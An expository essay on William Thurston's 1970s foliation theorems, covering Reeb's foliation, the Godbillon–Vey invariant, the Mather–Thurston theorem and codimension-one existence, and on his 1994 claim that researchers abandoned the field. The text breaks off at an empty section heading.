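# Thurston's foliation theorems, the field that emptied, and proofs no one else can absorb

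## Foliations and the essay in which Thurston described his work on them

Foliation theory is the part of topology and geometry that studies how to divide a space into layers that stack neatly, like the pages of a book. It took shape in Strasbourg in the 1940s. Between about 1970 and 1975, William Thurston, an American mathematician then in his twenties, settled its main open problems. He later wrote that other mathematicians then stopped going into the subject. His account appears in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay that is mostly about the broader question of what mathematicians accomplish when they prove things.

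### Leaves, planes and the 3-sphere

A manifold is a space that, near every point, looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension. The surface of a ball, called the 2-sphere, and the surface of a ring doughnut, called the torus, are two-dimensional manifolds. The 3-sphere, which consists of the points at distance one from the origin in four-dimensional space, is a three-dimensional manifold. All three are closed manifolds, meaning that they are finite in extent and have no edge.

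A foliation divides a manifold into layers of lower dimension, called leaves, that stack smoothly near every point. Its codimension is the dimension of the manifold minus the dimension of the leaves, so a foliation of a three-dimensional space by surfaces has codimension one. *Foliations on Complex Manifolds* (Araujo and Figueredo, 2022) gives the formal definition, which uses overlapping patches with coordinates $(x, y)$, where $x$ gives the position along a leaf and $y$ labels the leaf. Where two patches overlap, the change of coordinates must have the form $(x, y) \mapsto (f(x,y), g(y))$. Because the new label $g(y)$ depends only on the old label $y$, the layers of one patch continue into the layers of the next.

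Near any point, then, all foliations of a given codimension look alike, but they can differ in how their leaves continue farther away. For example, a torus made by gluing together the opposite sides of a square can be filled with parallel lines of slope $m$. If $m$ is rational, every line returns to its starting point, so the leaves are circles. If $m$ is irrational, the lines never close up, and each leaf passes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus.

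Nobody can fill the 2-sphere with curves in this way. Araujo and Figueredo explain that such a filling would give a smooth, nowhere-zero field of arrows along the curves, which would contradict the Poincaré–Hopf theorem. The theorem relates fields of arrows to a whole number called the Euler characteristic. For a surface cut into triangles, this number is corners minus edges plus triangles, which is 2 for the sphere and 0 for the torus. In higher dimensions the alternating count continues. A closed manifold has a nowhere-zero field of arrows exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. A codimension-one foliation requires the same condition, essentially because the direction across the leaves supplies the arrows. Spheres of even dimension have Euler characteristic 2, so they have no codimension-one foliation. There is no obvious obstruction for spheres of odd dimension, whose Euler characteristic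 is zero.

Heinz Hopf asked in 1935 whether the 3-sphere has a foliation by surfaces. Georges Reeb answered yes in the thesis he defended in Strasbourg in 1948, which Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, call the birth certificate of foliation theory. The topologist Raoul Bott went through Reeb's construction for the International Congress of Mathematicians, in the lecture *On Topological Obstructions to Integrability* (1970):

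1. Take the strip of the plane between two parallel lines. Fill it with the two edges and a family of U-shaped curves, all shifted copies of one another, whose arms run on forever and approach the edges without touching them.
2. Spin the strip about its centre line. It sweeps out a solid cylinder. The edges give the outer wall, and each U gives an infinitely deep cup.
3. Identify points whose positions along the axis differ by a whole number. The cylinder closes up into a solid torus. Its boundary is one leaf, and each cup has become a plane that coils round inside the ring, ever closer to the boundary.
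4. Join two of these solid tori along their boundaries. If one writes the 3-sphere as the pairs of complex numbers with $|z_1|^2 + |z_2|^2 = 1$, one solid torus is the region $|z_1| \le |z_2|$, the other is the region $|z_2| \le |z_1|$, and they meet where the two sizes are equal.

The result has one compact leaf, the shared torus, and every other leaf spirals towards it from one side or the other. This foliation is smooth but not analytic, meaning that convergent power series cannot describe it near the shared torus. A loop on that torus can run the long way round one of the two rings and the short way round the other. On the first ring's side, a path that follows a nearby leaf along this loop ends closer to the torus than it started, or farther away. On the other ring's side, such a path closes up exactly. The function from the path's starting point to its endpoint is therefore the identity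 on only one side of the torus, and no convergent power series can define such a function.

A plane field assigns to each point of a manifold a plane of directions, varying smoothly from point to point. It is integrable if the planes are tangent to the leaves of a foliation. A field of lines is always integrable, since solving a differential equation produces the curves, but a plane field may not be. If $X$ and $Y$ are two fields of arrows lying in the planes, a point that moves briefly along $X$, then along $Y$, then back along $X$, then back along $Y$ generally misses its starting place. The leading part of the gap is another field of arrows, the Lie bracket of $X$ and $Y$. If leaves exist, all four moves stay within one leaf, so the bracket lies in the plane. The Frobenius theorem gives the converse, that leaves exist if the bracket always lies in the plane. An example of a plane field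 that is not integrable is the one spanned by $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, x)$ at each point $(x, y, z)$ of ordinary space. The bracket is $(0, 0, 1)$, which lies outside the plane at every point, so no surface, however small, is tangent to these planes throughout.

The search for a foliation therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the manifold has a plane field of the right dimension, and the second is whether such a field, if it exists, can be deformed into an integrable one. Bott told the congress that topologists had understood the first question for years by translating it into homotopy theory, the study of maps up to continuous deformation. They were still working on the second.

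### The subject around 1970

There were few general theorems. In *Foliated Manifolds*, a set of early lectures on the work of Reeb and his supervisor Charles Ehresmann, Haefliger described the main results as "actually very few". One of them was Reeb's stability theorem, which concerns the fundamental group of a leaf, a record of the loops that cannot shrink to a point. Reeb proved that if a codimension-one foliation of a compact manifold has a compact, two-sided leaf whose fundamental group is finite, then all the leaves have the same shape.

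André Haefliger proved that a compact manifold can have an analytic codimension-one foliation only if its fundamental group is infinite. On a sphere of dimension two or more, every loop shrinks to a point, so the fundamental group is trivial and no such foliation exists. Reeb's foliation of the 3-sphere therefore could not have been analytic. In 1965 Sergei Novikov showed that every codimension-one foliation of the 3-sphere has a compact leaf, a torus that bounds a solid torus foliated in the same way as Reeb's.

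The most powerful tool was also Haefliger's. On each patch, a foliation of codimension $q$ gives a map to $q$-dimensional space that sends each point to the label of its leaf. Haefliger allowed these maps to fold and bunch up, which amounts to allowing foliations with singularities. These more general objects, now called Haefliger structures, can be defined on any space and behave well under deformation. He then found a single "classifying space" such that Haefliger structures on a space $X$ correspond, up to a suitable equivalence, to maps from $X$ into it. He presented the idea in 1969 to an audience huddled in a weather station at the top of Mont Aigoual, in the Cévennes. Older geometers still recalled the cold, according to Le Monde's *André Haefliger, the contagious passion for math* (2023).

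Haefliger structures worked very well on open manifolds, which extend to infinity. Results of Anthony Phillips and Mikhail Gromov let one push a structure's singularities out to infinity, leaving a true foliation, as long as the structure fits the tangent directions of the manifold. This turned the existence problem for open manifolds into a problem about maps, of a type that topologists had standard methods for. The problem remained unsolved for closed manifolds, which have no infinity to push the singularities to.

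The tool was also hard to learn. Richard Palais, reviewing the 1958 thesis in which Haefliger introduced these structures, complained that a reader had to get through some twenty-five pages and several hundred definitions before learning what a foliation was, and predicted that the formalism would put off otherwise interested readers. Ohshika and Papadopoulos, who quote the review in *A Glimpse into Thurston's Work* (2020), remark that the notion proved to be of paramount importance. Both judgments seem fair, and Palais's means that the literature on foliations was already hard to enter more than ten years before Thurston added to it.

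On the negative side, Bott had what he called a "meager crop" of theorems, and the main one was his own. Pontrjagin classes measure how a family of planes twists as one moves around a manifold. Bott proved that for the directions crossing the leaves of a foliation of codimension $q$, every product of Pontrjagin classes vanishes if its degree exceeds $2q$. One can carry these directions along a leaf without twisting, so each factor of curvature must involve at least one of the $q$ transverse directions. A product of more than $q$ factors must use one of them twice, which makes it zero. A plane field that violates Bott's condition is not integrable and cannot be deformed into one that is.

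In codimension one this condition rules nothing out, because a single crossing direction has no nontrivial Pontrjagin classes. So in the case closest to Reeb's example, nobody knew of an obstruction beyond the Euler characteristic or had a general construction. "Concerning the higher spheres we know very little," Bott said, and he could not tell his audience whether any sphere of odd dimension above three had a codimension-one foliation. A footnote to the printed lecture, dated 10 November 1970, adds that Blaine Lawson had just constructed such foliations on spheres of dimension $2^k + 3$ (5, 7, 11, 19 and so on). Laudenbach and Papadopoulos list several other people who found foliations on particular manifolds in these years, sometimes in only one dimension.

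Much of this work was French. Reeb, Haefliger, René Thom and Jean-Louis Koszul had gathered around Ehresmann in Strasbourg. By 1970 topologists and specialists in dynamical systems were also working on foliations at Orsay, south of Paris, in a mathematics department only a few years old. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos call France the world centre of the subject at that time. Haefliger had moved to Geneva, where he drew visitors from around the world, and Thurston was a graduate student in Berkeley.

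### Thurston and the question he preferred

Thurston (1946–2012) gave his goal in his high school yearbook as "to understand". He took his doctorate in 1972 with a thesis on foliations and became a professor at Princeton in 1974, aged 27. According to MacTutor's *William Paul Thurston*, he won the Veblen Prize in 1976 for his work on foliations and the Fields Medal in 1982 for his later work on manifolds of two and three dimensions.

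Thurston wrote the 1994 essay in reply to *Theoretical Mathematics*, an article from the year before in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked whether speculative mathematics is dangerous. One paragraph of their article portrayed his work in a way he did not recognise. He answered by going back to what mathematicians are trying to do. He set aside the natural opening question, "How do mathematicians prove theorems?", because it assumes that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of proving theorems. He asked instead, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?"

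His first example was the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a massive computer calculation, and a controversy followed. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. People knew the theorem was true, he wrote, but still wanted a proof that a human being could understand. He compared this to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and finding that a list was not what he wanted. Some critics did worry about relying on a calculation too long to check by hand, so Thurston's is not the only possible reading of the dispute.

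People easily confuse three things that are distinct here. A mathematical community may know that a theorem is true. It may have a certified proof, meaning that referees or a proof-checking program have established that the proof is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. And it may have absorbed the proof, meaning that several members can explain it, adapt it and use its ideas on new problems without the author's help.

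Thurston's essay contains examples of almost every mismatch between certification and shared understanding. Experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Checking revealed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. As a student, Thurston came across published theorems that had passed certification but that people in the field knew to be false. He also found results that everyone could explain but that had never been written down.

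Thurston granted that people sometimes want a validated result only "so that they can quote it and rely on it", and for that purpose certification is enough. But he also imagined one person proving every theorem that lay in a field's path, and concluded that "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". "Wasted" is a strong word for theorems that are true, checked and available to quote, and it raises the question of what a field loses when its members know that a theorem is true and have a certified proof, but have never absorbed it.

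## What Thurston proved about foliations, 1971–1976

Thurston published his foliation theorems in a handful of papers between 1972 and 1976, two of them only four pages long. In the earliest, he showed how many different foliations a single manifold can have. Most of the others are about when a manifold has a foliation at all.

### The Godbillon–Vey number

In 1971 Claude Godbillon, a former student of Reeb, and Jacques Vey, a young visitor to Strasbourg, found how to use differential forms to compute a real number from a codimension-one foliation of a closed oriented 3-manifold. A 1-form $\omega$ assigns a number to each direction at a point, and wherever $\omega$ is non-zero, the directions it sends to 0 make up a plane. The wedge product $\wedge$ multiplies forms and changes sign when two 1-forms are swapped, so $\omega\wedge\omega=0$. The operator $d$ differentiates forms and gives zero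 when applied twice. By Stokes's theorem, the integral of a derivative over a closed manifold is zero.

In this language the Frobenius condition for a plane field to be integrable is $\omega\wedge d\omega=0$. For the non-integrable field spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,x)$, one can take $\omega=dz-x\,dy$, and $\omega\wedge d\omega=-dx\wedge dy\wedge dz$ is nowhere zero. If the condition does hold, $d\omega$ has $\omega$ as a factor, and one can choose a 1-form $\eta$ with $d\omega=\omega\wedge\eta$. Since $\omega$ measures the gap between neighbouring leaves, $\eta$ gives, up to sign, the relative rate at which the gap widens as one moves along a leaf. The Godbillon–Vey number is

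$$GV=\int_M \eta\wedge d\eta .$$

Thurston described it as measuring a "helical wobble" of the leaves.

The recipe leaves some freedom in choosing $\eta$ and $\omega$, and the answer does not depend on either choice. Differentiating $d\omega=\omega\wedge\eta$ gives $0=d\omega\wedge\eta-\omega\wedge d\eta$. The first term on the right is $\omega\wedge\eta\wedge\eta=0$, so $\omega\wedge d\eta=0$. Now suppose $\eta'$ also satisfies $d\omega=\omega\wedge\eta'$. Then $\omega\wedge(\eta'-\eta)=0$, so $\eta'=\eta+f\omega$ for some function $f$. Multiplying out, all but two of the terms vanish and

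$$\eta'\wedge d\eta'=\eta\wedge d\eta+d(f\,d\omega).$$

The extra term is a derivative, so by Stokes's theorem it integrates to zero. The only other choice is $\omega$ itself, which can be replaced by $h\omega$ for any function $h$ that is never zero, since both forms define the same planes. This replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-d\log|h|$ and changes the integrand by $-d(\log|h|\,d\eta)$, which is also a derivative.

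The Godbillon–Vey invariant is zero for simple foliations. For parallel planes in a three-dimensional torus, $\omega$ has constant coefficients, so $d\omega=0$ and one can take $\eta=0$. The invariant is also zero for Reeb's foliation of the 3-sphere. Inside one of its solid tori, let $r$ be the distance from the core and $z$ the position along it. By symmetry $\omega=f(r)\,dr+g(r)\,dz$, and one can choose $\eta$ of the same kind. A non-zero 3-form needs three independent 1-forms, and only $dr$ and $dz$ are available, so $\eta\wedge d\eta=0$.

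At first nobody knew whether the number could be anything else. Robert Roussarie heard of the problem at a meeting in Oberwolfach in May 1971 and, according to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, found a non-zero example immediately. It lives on a closed quotient of $SL(2,\mathbb{R})$, the group of real $2\times 2$ matrices with determinant 1. Three matrices span the directions at the identity:

$$A=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad E=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad F=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

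Their brackets are $[A,E]=E$, $[A,F]=-F$ and $[E,F]=2A$. Left multiplication carries the three directions to every other point of the group, and they survive when one divides by a discrete subgroup acting on the left. Let $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and $\varphi$ be the 1-forms that read off the $A$, $E$ and $F$ components of a direction. The rule $d\theta(U,V)=-\theta([U,V])$ turns the brackets into

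$$d\alpha=-2\,\varepsilon\wedge\varphi,\qquad d\varepsilon=-\alpha\wedge\varepsilon,\qquad d\varphi=\alpha\wedge\varphi .$$

The planes spanned by $A$ and $E$ are integrable, because $[A,E]=E$ lies in them, and they belong to $\omega=\varphi$. Since $d\varphi=\varphi\wedge(-\alpha)$, one can take $\eta=-\alpha$. Then

$$\eta\wedge d\eta=\alpha\wedge d\alpha=-2\,\alpha\wedge\varepsilon\wedge\varphi .$$

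The form $\alpha\wedge\varepsilon\wedge\varphi$ measures volume, so the Godbillon–Vey number is $-2$ times the volume of the quotient.

Among these quotients are the spaces of unit tangent vectors on closed surfaces of constant curvature $-1$. For them the number is, up to sign, $2\pi$ times the area of the surface. The area depends only on how many holes the surface has, so the values are discrete, with $8\pi^2$ for two holes, $16\pi^2$ for three, and so on.

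Thurston got rid of the jumps by allowing surfaces with corners. He had sent a preprint to the topologist John Milnor by November 1971 and published it the next year as *Noncobordant foliations of $S^3$* (Thurston 1972). In it he proved that the Godbillon–Vey numbers of foliations of the 3-sphere take every real value. His foliations depend on convex polygons in the hyperbolic plane, as Ohshika and Papadopoulos explain, and the Godbillon–Vey number of each is the area of its polygon, up to a constant factor.

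In outline, Thurston sews two copies of the polygon together along their edges. The result is a sphere with curvature $-1$ except at the corners, and the unit directions over its smooth part carry a foliation like Roussarie's. He cuts out a neighbourhood of each corner, bends the leaves so that they spiral onto the resulting boundary tori, and glues in solid tori with Reeb's foliation, choosing the gluing so that the whole space is the 3-sphere. The added pieces contribute nothing, for the same reason that Reeb's foliation gives zero, so only the area counts. A hyperbolic polygon with $n$ sides and angles $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ has area $(n-2)\pi-\sum\theta_i$, which varies continuously with the angles and can be as large as one likes with enough sides. Reversing the orientation of the 3-sphere gives the negative values.

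The paper's title refers to a consequence, that the 3-sphere carries uncountably many foliations of which no two are cobordant. Two foliated 3-manifolds are cobordant if together they bound a 4-manifold with a foliation that restricts to theirs. By Stokes's theorem, the difference between their Godbillon–Vey numbers is then the integral of $d\eta\wedge d\eta$ over the 4-manifold. Because $\omega\wedge d\eta=0$, the form $d\eta$ has $\omega$ as a factor, so $d\eta\wedge d\eta=0$. Foliations with different numbers are therefore never cobordant. In *Foliations*, a survey written while these results were coming out, Lawson (1974) left open whether two foliations with the same number must be cobordant.

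### Codimension above one

Gromov and Phillips could remove the singularities of a Haefliger structure only on open manifolds. Thurston showed how to remove them on closed manifolds too, as long as the codimension is at least two. He lectured on this at Orsay in 1972 and published it in *The Theory of Foliations of Codimension Greater than One* (1974). Lawson, who added the result to his survey at the proof stage, called the theory "startling and beautiful".

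Thurston proved that a plane field of codimension $q\ge 2$ on a compact manifold can be deformed into a foliation if and only if its normal bundle, the family of directions that cross the planes, is also the normal bundle of some Haefliger structure. The condition is clearly necessary, since a foliation is itself a Haefliger structure. The hard part is proving that it is sufficient, which replaces a question about differential equations with one about maps into Haefliger's classifying space.

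For fields of 2-planes, the required map always exists. Topologists build it one cell at a time. To extend it over a cell of dimension $j+1$, they must shrink a certain $j$-dimensional sphere to a point in an auxiliary space, which classifies Haefliger structures whose normal bundle comes with a fixed set of coordinates. Haefliger had shown that spheres of dimension up to $q$ shrink there, and Thurston added dimension $q+1$. A manifold with two-dimensional leaves has dimension $q+2$, so these results cover every cell. Hence one can deform any 2-plane field on a closed manifold of dimension four or more into a smooth foliation.

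Earlier mathematicians had filled such gaps one by one. Lawson reports that they had used several unrelated constructions to find foliations of the 7-sphere of codimension 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but had none of codimension 2. Thurston's theorem supplied one. Reeb had asked whether every sphere with a plane field of some codimension also has a foliation of that codimension. The theorem also shows that on a sphere of any dimension $n$, every field of $k$-planes with $1<k\le n/2$ can be deformed into a foliation.

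The condition on the normal bundle is unnecessary if the leaves must be smooth but may fit together only continuously. Every plane field of codimension 2 or more deforms into a foliation of this weaker kind. For example, complex projective 5-space, a closed manifold of real dimension 10, has plane fields of codimension 2. By Bott's theorem none of them deforms into a smooth foliation, but they all deform into foliations of the weaker kind.

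### Foliations and groups of diffeomorphisms

The extra dimension $q+1$ came from a theorem about groups. A diffeomorphism of a space is a smooth map from the space to itself with a smooth inverse. To build a foliation from a diffeomorphism of a space $X$, one takes the product of $X$ with an interval, foliates it by the intervals, and glues one end to the other by the diffeomorphism. The intervals join up into leaves that cross every copy of $X$. More complicated gluing patterns can use a whole group of diffeomorphisms at once.

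John Mather had proved in codimension one that, as far as homology can detect, diffeomorphisms of the line account for all the Haefliger structures that the auxiliary space classifies. Thurston (1974), in *Foliations and groups of diffeomorphisms*, extended this to every codimension. The Mather–Thurston theorem gives a map

$$B\overline{\mathrm{Diff}}_c(\mathbb{R}^q)\longrightarrow \Omega^q B\overline{\Gamma}_q$$

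that induces an isomorphism on homology. The space on the left encodes the group of diffeomorphisms of $\mathbb{R}^q$ that move points only within a bounded region. The space on the right consists of $q$-fold loops in the auxiliary space, which is written $B\overline{\Gamma}_q$.

In 1971 Michel Herman showed that the diffeomorphisms of a torus that can be continuously deformed to the identity form a simple group. The only normal subgroups of a simple group, meaning subgroups that conjugation maps to themselves, are the identity alone and the whole group. Thurston combined Herman's result with his own theorem to show that spheres of dimension $q+1$ can be shrunk to a point in the auxiliary space, which yielded foliations. Using a related theorem of his own and earlier work by David Epstein, he also extended Herman's result to every closed manifold. *Quasi-complementary foliations and the Mather-Thurston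 theorem* (Meigniez, 2018) gives another proof of the theorem Thurston had combined with Herman's result, adapting a process that Thurston called "inflation".

### A stronger stability theorem

In another 1974 paper, Thurston strengthened Reeb's stability theorem. Reeb needed the compact leaf to have a finite fundamental group, but Thurston assumed only that its first real cohomology is zero. This means that if every loop in the leaf is assigned a real number, and the numbers add when loops are joined end to end, then all the numbers must be zero. The leaves still all have the same shape and are the fibres of a map from the manifold to a circle or an interval.

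In outline, the proof starts with a small segment that crosses the leaf at 0. Carrying it round a loop in the leaf, following the nearby leaves, gives a map $h$ of the segment with $h(0)=0$. The numbers $\log h'(0)$ add when loops are joined. By assumption, any assignment of numbers to loops that adds in this way is zero, so $h'(0)=1$ for every loop. The displacements $h(x)-x$ also add approximately, and the approximation improves as $x$ approaches 0. If some of the maps moved points arbitrarily close to 0, rescaling these displacements would give, in the limit, a non-zero additive assignment, which the assumption rules out. Hence every $h$ is the identity near 0, and the nearby leaves are copies of the compact leaf.

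The argument uses derivatives, and Thurston gave an example showing that the theorem fails for foliations that are only continuous. For surfaces in a 3-manifold, the theorem adds nothing to Reeb's, because the only closed surfaces with vanishing first real cohomology are the sphere and the projective plane, whose fundamental groups are finite. It first goes beyond Reeb's theorem when the leaves are three-dimensional. As a corollary, many manifolds with boundary have no foliation for which the boundary is a leaf.

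### Codimension one

Emery Thomas conjectured that a closed manifold has a smooth codimension-one foliation exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. This was the main conjecture about such foliations, and by the time of Lawson's survey there was good evidence for it, all from special classes of manifolds.

Every closed 3-manifold was already known to have a foliation. In 1923 James Alexander had shown that every closed orientable 3-manifold has the structure of an open book, with surfaces arranged like pages around a spine made of circles. Bending the pages so that they spiral onto tori around the spine, and filling the tori as Reeb did, gives a foliation. Topologists noticed this use of Alexander's theorem only around 1970, after W. B. R. Lickorish, Novikov and Heiner Zieschang had found other proofs. John Wood proved the non-orientable case. In higher dimensions, Alan Durfee and Itiro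 Tamura independently completed Lawson's work on spheres by foliating every sphere of odd dimension. Norbert A'Campo foliated closed 5-manifolds in which every loop can be shrunk to a point, and Tamura foliated closed $(2k+1)$-manifolds in which every sphere of dimension below $k$ can be.

These proofs relied on classifying or decomposing the manifolds in question, and Lawson thought the known classification results were nearly exhausted. In dimensions divisible by four, nobody had an example with non-zero signature, a whole number computed from how half-dimensional pieces of the manifold intersect. Someone had published one, but the proof contained an error.

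Thurston's *Existence of codimension-one foliations* (*Annals of Mathematics*, 1976) proved Thomas's conjecture for all closed manifolds. It also contains the stronger result that one can deform every field of hyperplanes (planes of codimension one) into a smooth foliation.

The easy half of the conjecture is that a closed manifold $M$ with a foliation has Euler characteristic $\chi(M)=0$. If one can choose a direction perpendicular to the leaves continuously over all of $M$, this gives a nowhere-zero vector field, so $\chi(M)=0$. If not, let $M'$ be the space of pairs consisting of a point of $M$ and one of the two perpendicular directions there. $M'$ is a closed manifold that covers $M$ twice and inherits the foliation. Each point of $M'$ comes with a direction, so $\chi(M')=0$ by the first case. The Euler characteristic doubles in a double cover, so $2\chi(M)=\chi(M')=0$ and therefore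 $\chi(M)=0$.

For the other half, suppose $\chi(M)=0$. Then $M$ has a nowhere-zero vector field, and the hyperplanes perpendicular to it form a hyperplane field. The hard part is deforming this hyperplane field until it is integrable.

The theorem lets us decide whether a closed manifold has a foliation by computing its Euler characteristic. If the manifold has odd dimension $n$, Poincaré duality matches the contribution of each dimension $i$ to the Euler characteristic with an equal contribution of opposite sign from dimension $n-i$. So $\chi=0$, and every such manifold has a foliation, including every closed 3-manifold and the 5-sphere. The 4-sphere has no foliation because its Euler characteristic is 2.

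The theorem also answered the question about signature. In 1974 Lawson had picked out as a test case a manifold of signature 2, made from two copies of the complex projective plane and two copies of the product of a circle and a 3-sphere. The four pieces are joined by cutting out balls and gluing along the boundaries. Each projective plane has Euler characteristic 3, each product has Euler characteristic 0, and each of the three joins lowers the total by 2, so the manifold has Euler characteristic $3+3+0+0-6=0$. By Thurston's theorem, it has a foliation.

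### The construction in dimension three

Thurston's method is easiest to follow in dimension three, where it mainly gave a new proof of a known result. Wood had proved in 1969 that plane fields on closed 3-manifolds deform into foliations, at least when one can consistently choose a direction across the planes.

Any such construction must greatly change the plane field somewhere, as an argument in Lawson's survey shows. The 3-sphere is the set of unit vectors $Z$ in two-dimensional complex space, and the flow on it with velocity $iZ$ preserves volume. If a foliation were everywhere transverse to this flow, then by Novikov's theorem it would have a compact leaf, a torus bounding a solid torus. The flow would cross this torus in the same direction at every point and so would carry one side of it strictly inside itself, which is impossible for a flow that preserves volume. Deforming the field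 of planes perpendicular to the flow into any foliation must therefore turn some of those planes through at least 90 degrees.

Thurston confined the difficulty to small regions. This account follows Eynard's *On the connected components of the space of codimension one foliations*. Thurston starts with any plane field $\xi$ on a closed 3-manifold and cuts the manifold into tetrahedra. The aim is to arrange them so that $\xi$ is nearly constant on each one and transverse to every edge and face, meaning that the planes of $\xi$ never contain the direction of an edge or coincide with a face.

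Thurston did this in his 1974 paper on higher codimension with a technique called jiggling, which subdivides the tetrahedra very finely and then moves the vertices slightly until no edge or face is in a bad position. Fokma (2025), in *Thurston's jiggling*, notes that Thurston considered the lemma intuitive enough to accept without a formal proof. Thurston gave one anyway, in detail for flat space and as a sketch for general manifolds, and the proof is subtle.

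Smaller tetrahedra leave less room to move the vertices. But if the tetrahedra have size about $s$, moving a vertex by a small fixed fraction of $s$ tilts the edges and faces that meet it by an angle that does not depend on $s$. The vertex has to avoid one thin slab of bad positions for each neighbouring edge or face. With a careless subdivision, more and more tetrahedra might meet at a vertex, or the tetrahedra might become long and thin, and the slabs could then cover every position available to the vertex. To prevent this, Thurston fitted each tetrahedron into a cube, cut the cube into smaller cubes, and cut each of those into six tetrahedra. However fine this subdivision is, the number of neighbours of a vertex stays below a fixed bound and the shapes do not degenerate, so one can always achieve some fixed minimum tilt. The direction of $\xi$ varies within a tetrahedron by an amount proportional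 to $s$. Once $s$ is small enough, the tilt exceeds this variation, and every edge and face is transverse to $\xi$.

The next step makes $\xi$ integrable near the vertices, then near the edges, then near the faces. Suppose $\xi$ is already integrable near the edges of a triangular face. At each point of the face, the plane of $\xi$ cuts the face in a line. Line fields are always integrable, so these lines join up into curves that fill the face. The plane also contains a direction that leads off the face. Pushing the curves in that direction sweeps out surfaces, whose tangent planes replace $\xi$ near the face. Close to the edges nothing changes, because the existing leaves contain both the curves and the direction of the push. Once this is done for every face, the leaves fill everything except a ball-shaped hole inside each tetrahedron.

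Filling these holes is the hard part. Because $\xi$ is nearly horizontal near such a ball, the leaves outside meet its boundary sphere in curves that run round it like lines of latitude, with poles at the top and bottom. If all the curves close up, horizontal discs fill the ball. In general, though, the curves spiral from one pole towards the other, and no foliation of the ball can match them. Its leaves near a pole would have to be small discs, and by Reeb's stability theorem all the other leaves would be discs too, bounded by closed curves.

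Thurston got round this by making the holes larger. Suppose an arc outside the ball runs from one pole to the other, always crossing the leaves in the same direction. He drilled a tunnel along the arc. The ball and the tunnel together form a solid torus, and every leaf curve on its boundary runs across the long direction of the ring. If we start at a point $y$ on a boundary circle that goes the long way round, and follow the leaf curve once the short way round, we return to the circle at a point $f(y)$. The map $f$ is a diffeomorphism of the circle and contains all the information needed to fill the hole.

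If $f$ is the identity, discs fill the solid torus. If $f$ is a rotation, the leaves can spiral inwards onto a smaller torus, with Reeb's foliation inside it. For the general case, let $H$ be the set of all diffeomorphisms $f$ for which a filling exists. If $f$ and $g$ belong to $H$, so does their composition, because the two filled solid tori can sit side by side inside a larger one, with the leaves extended across the space between them. Mirror images give inverses, and changes of coordinates on the circle give conjugates. So $H$ is a normal subgroup of the group of orientation-preserving diffeomorphisms of the circle. By Herman's theorem, that larger group is simple. Since $H$ contains the rotations, it is not trivial, so it must be the whole group, and every such hole has a filling.

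Later proofs make the filling more concrete. Eynard-Bontemps (2025), in *Deforming foliations and commuting diffeomorphisms*, credits one to Paul Schweitzer and Audrey Larcanché. Their proof uses another theorem of Herman's, that every $f$ is a rotation composed with a map that becomes the rotation by the golden ratio after a change of coordinates. Two Reeb-type solid tori, placed side by side, can then fill any hole.

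The arcs may not exist at first, because a compact leaf can let arcs through in only one direction. An arc that enters one of Reeb's solid tori, always crossing leaves in the same direction, can never get out. Thurston therefore removed the compact leaves before drilling. He made two small new holes centred on such a leaf and altered the foliation in a short passage between them, so that what remained of the leaf spiralled round the holes and was no longer compact. Since the manifold is compact, finitely many repetitions remove every compact leaf, and the arcs then exist. *Segue* (2024), a post on the blog And Other Withered Stumps Of Time that works through the proof, finds the arcs differently. It makes the leaves spiral clockwise round some tetrahedra and anticlockwise round their neighbours, so an arc that cannot get past one tetrahedron detours through the next.

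The construction needs only patience and careful estimates until the holes have to be filled. Filling them requires Herman's theorem, which is not about 3-manifolds and which further subdivision could not replace. The filling also puts back many of the compact leaves that Thurston had just removed, because the Reeb pieces contain tori. Novikov's theorem makes compact leaves unavoidable on the 3-sphere. Thurston himself pointed out that foliations built so locally are hard to picture.

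## Did researchers leave the field, and was Thurston the cause?

By 1976 mathematicians knew exactly which closed manifolds have a codimension-one foliation, and in higher codimension they could reduce the question to one about maps. Thurston described what happened next in about a page of his 1994 essay. He wrote that when he started, foliations drew a lot of attention from geometric topologists, differential geometers and people in dynamical systems. He proved theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years "a dramatic evacuation of the field" began. Mathematicians told him they were giving or receiving advice to stay out of foliations because "Thurston was cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon he turned to other interests too.

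Thurston denied that the subject had run out of questions. He wrote that many interesting ones remained and that people could probably make progress on them. The few who had stayed or joined had done interesting work, and some parts of the theory were thriving. But he thought that few mathematicians in 1994 understood anything close to what specialists had understood twenty years earlier, and that neighbouring subjects had advanced more slowly as a result. He thought researchers had quit the field mainly because his proofs were hard to learn and he had left others too little credit to earn.

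Thurston wrote this almost twenty years after the events, and he named none of the people who gave or received the advice. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, warn against drawing general conclusions from the remarks of famous mathematicians, and his essay is their main example. They point out that people quote it as the disinterested wisdom of a senior researcher, although he was defending himself against the charge that he had claimed theorems without properly proving them. They also cite experiments on how widely mathematicians differ in judging proofs. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate a short proof from a collection of famously neat ones, and most placed it below the middle of the aesthetic scale. In another survey, 109 mathematicians judged a proof from undergraduate calculus, which 29 called valid and 80 called invalid.

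This warning applies less to Thurston's account of the evacuation than to his views on proof, because here he was reporting events. But he also needed the account to defend himself against Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised how he presented his later work on 3-manifolds, where he taught his ideas first and published proofs slowly. His defence was stronger if foliations had fared badly under ordinary publication. Nothing suggests that he invented any of it, and he admitted to regrets about parts of his career, but it would still be good to have an account from someone else.

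### Who left and who stayed

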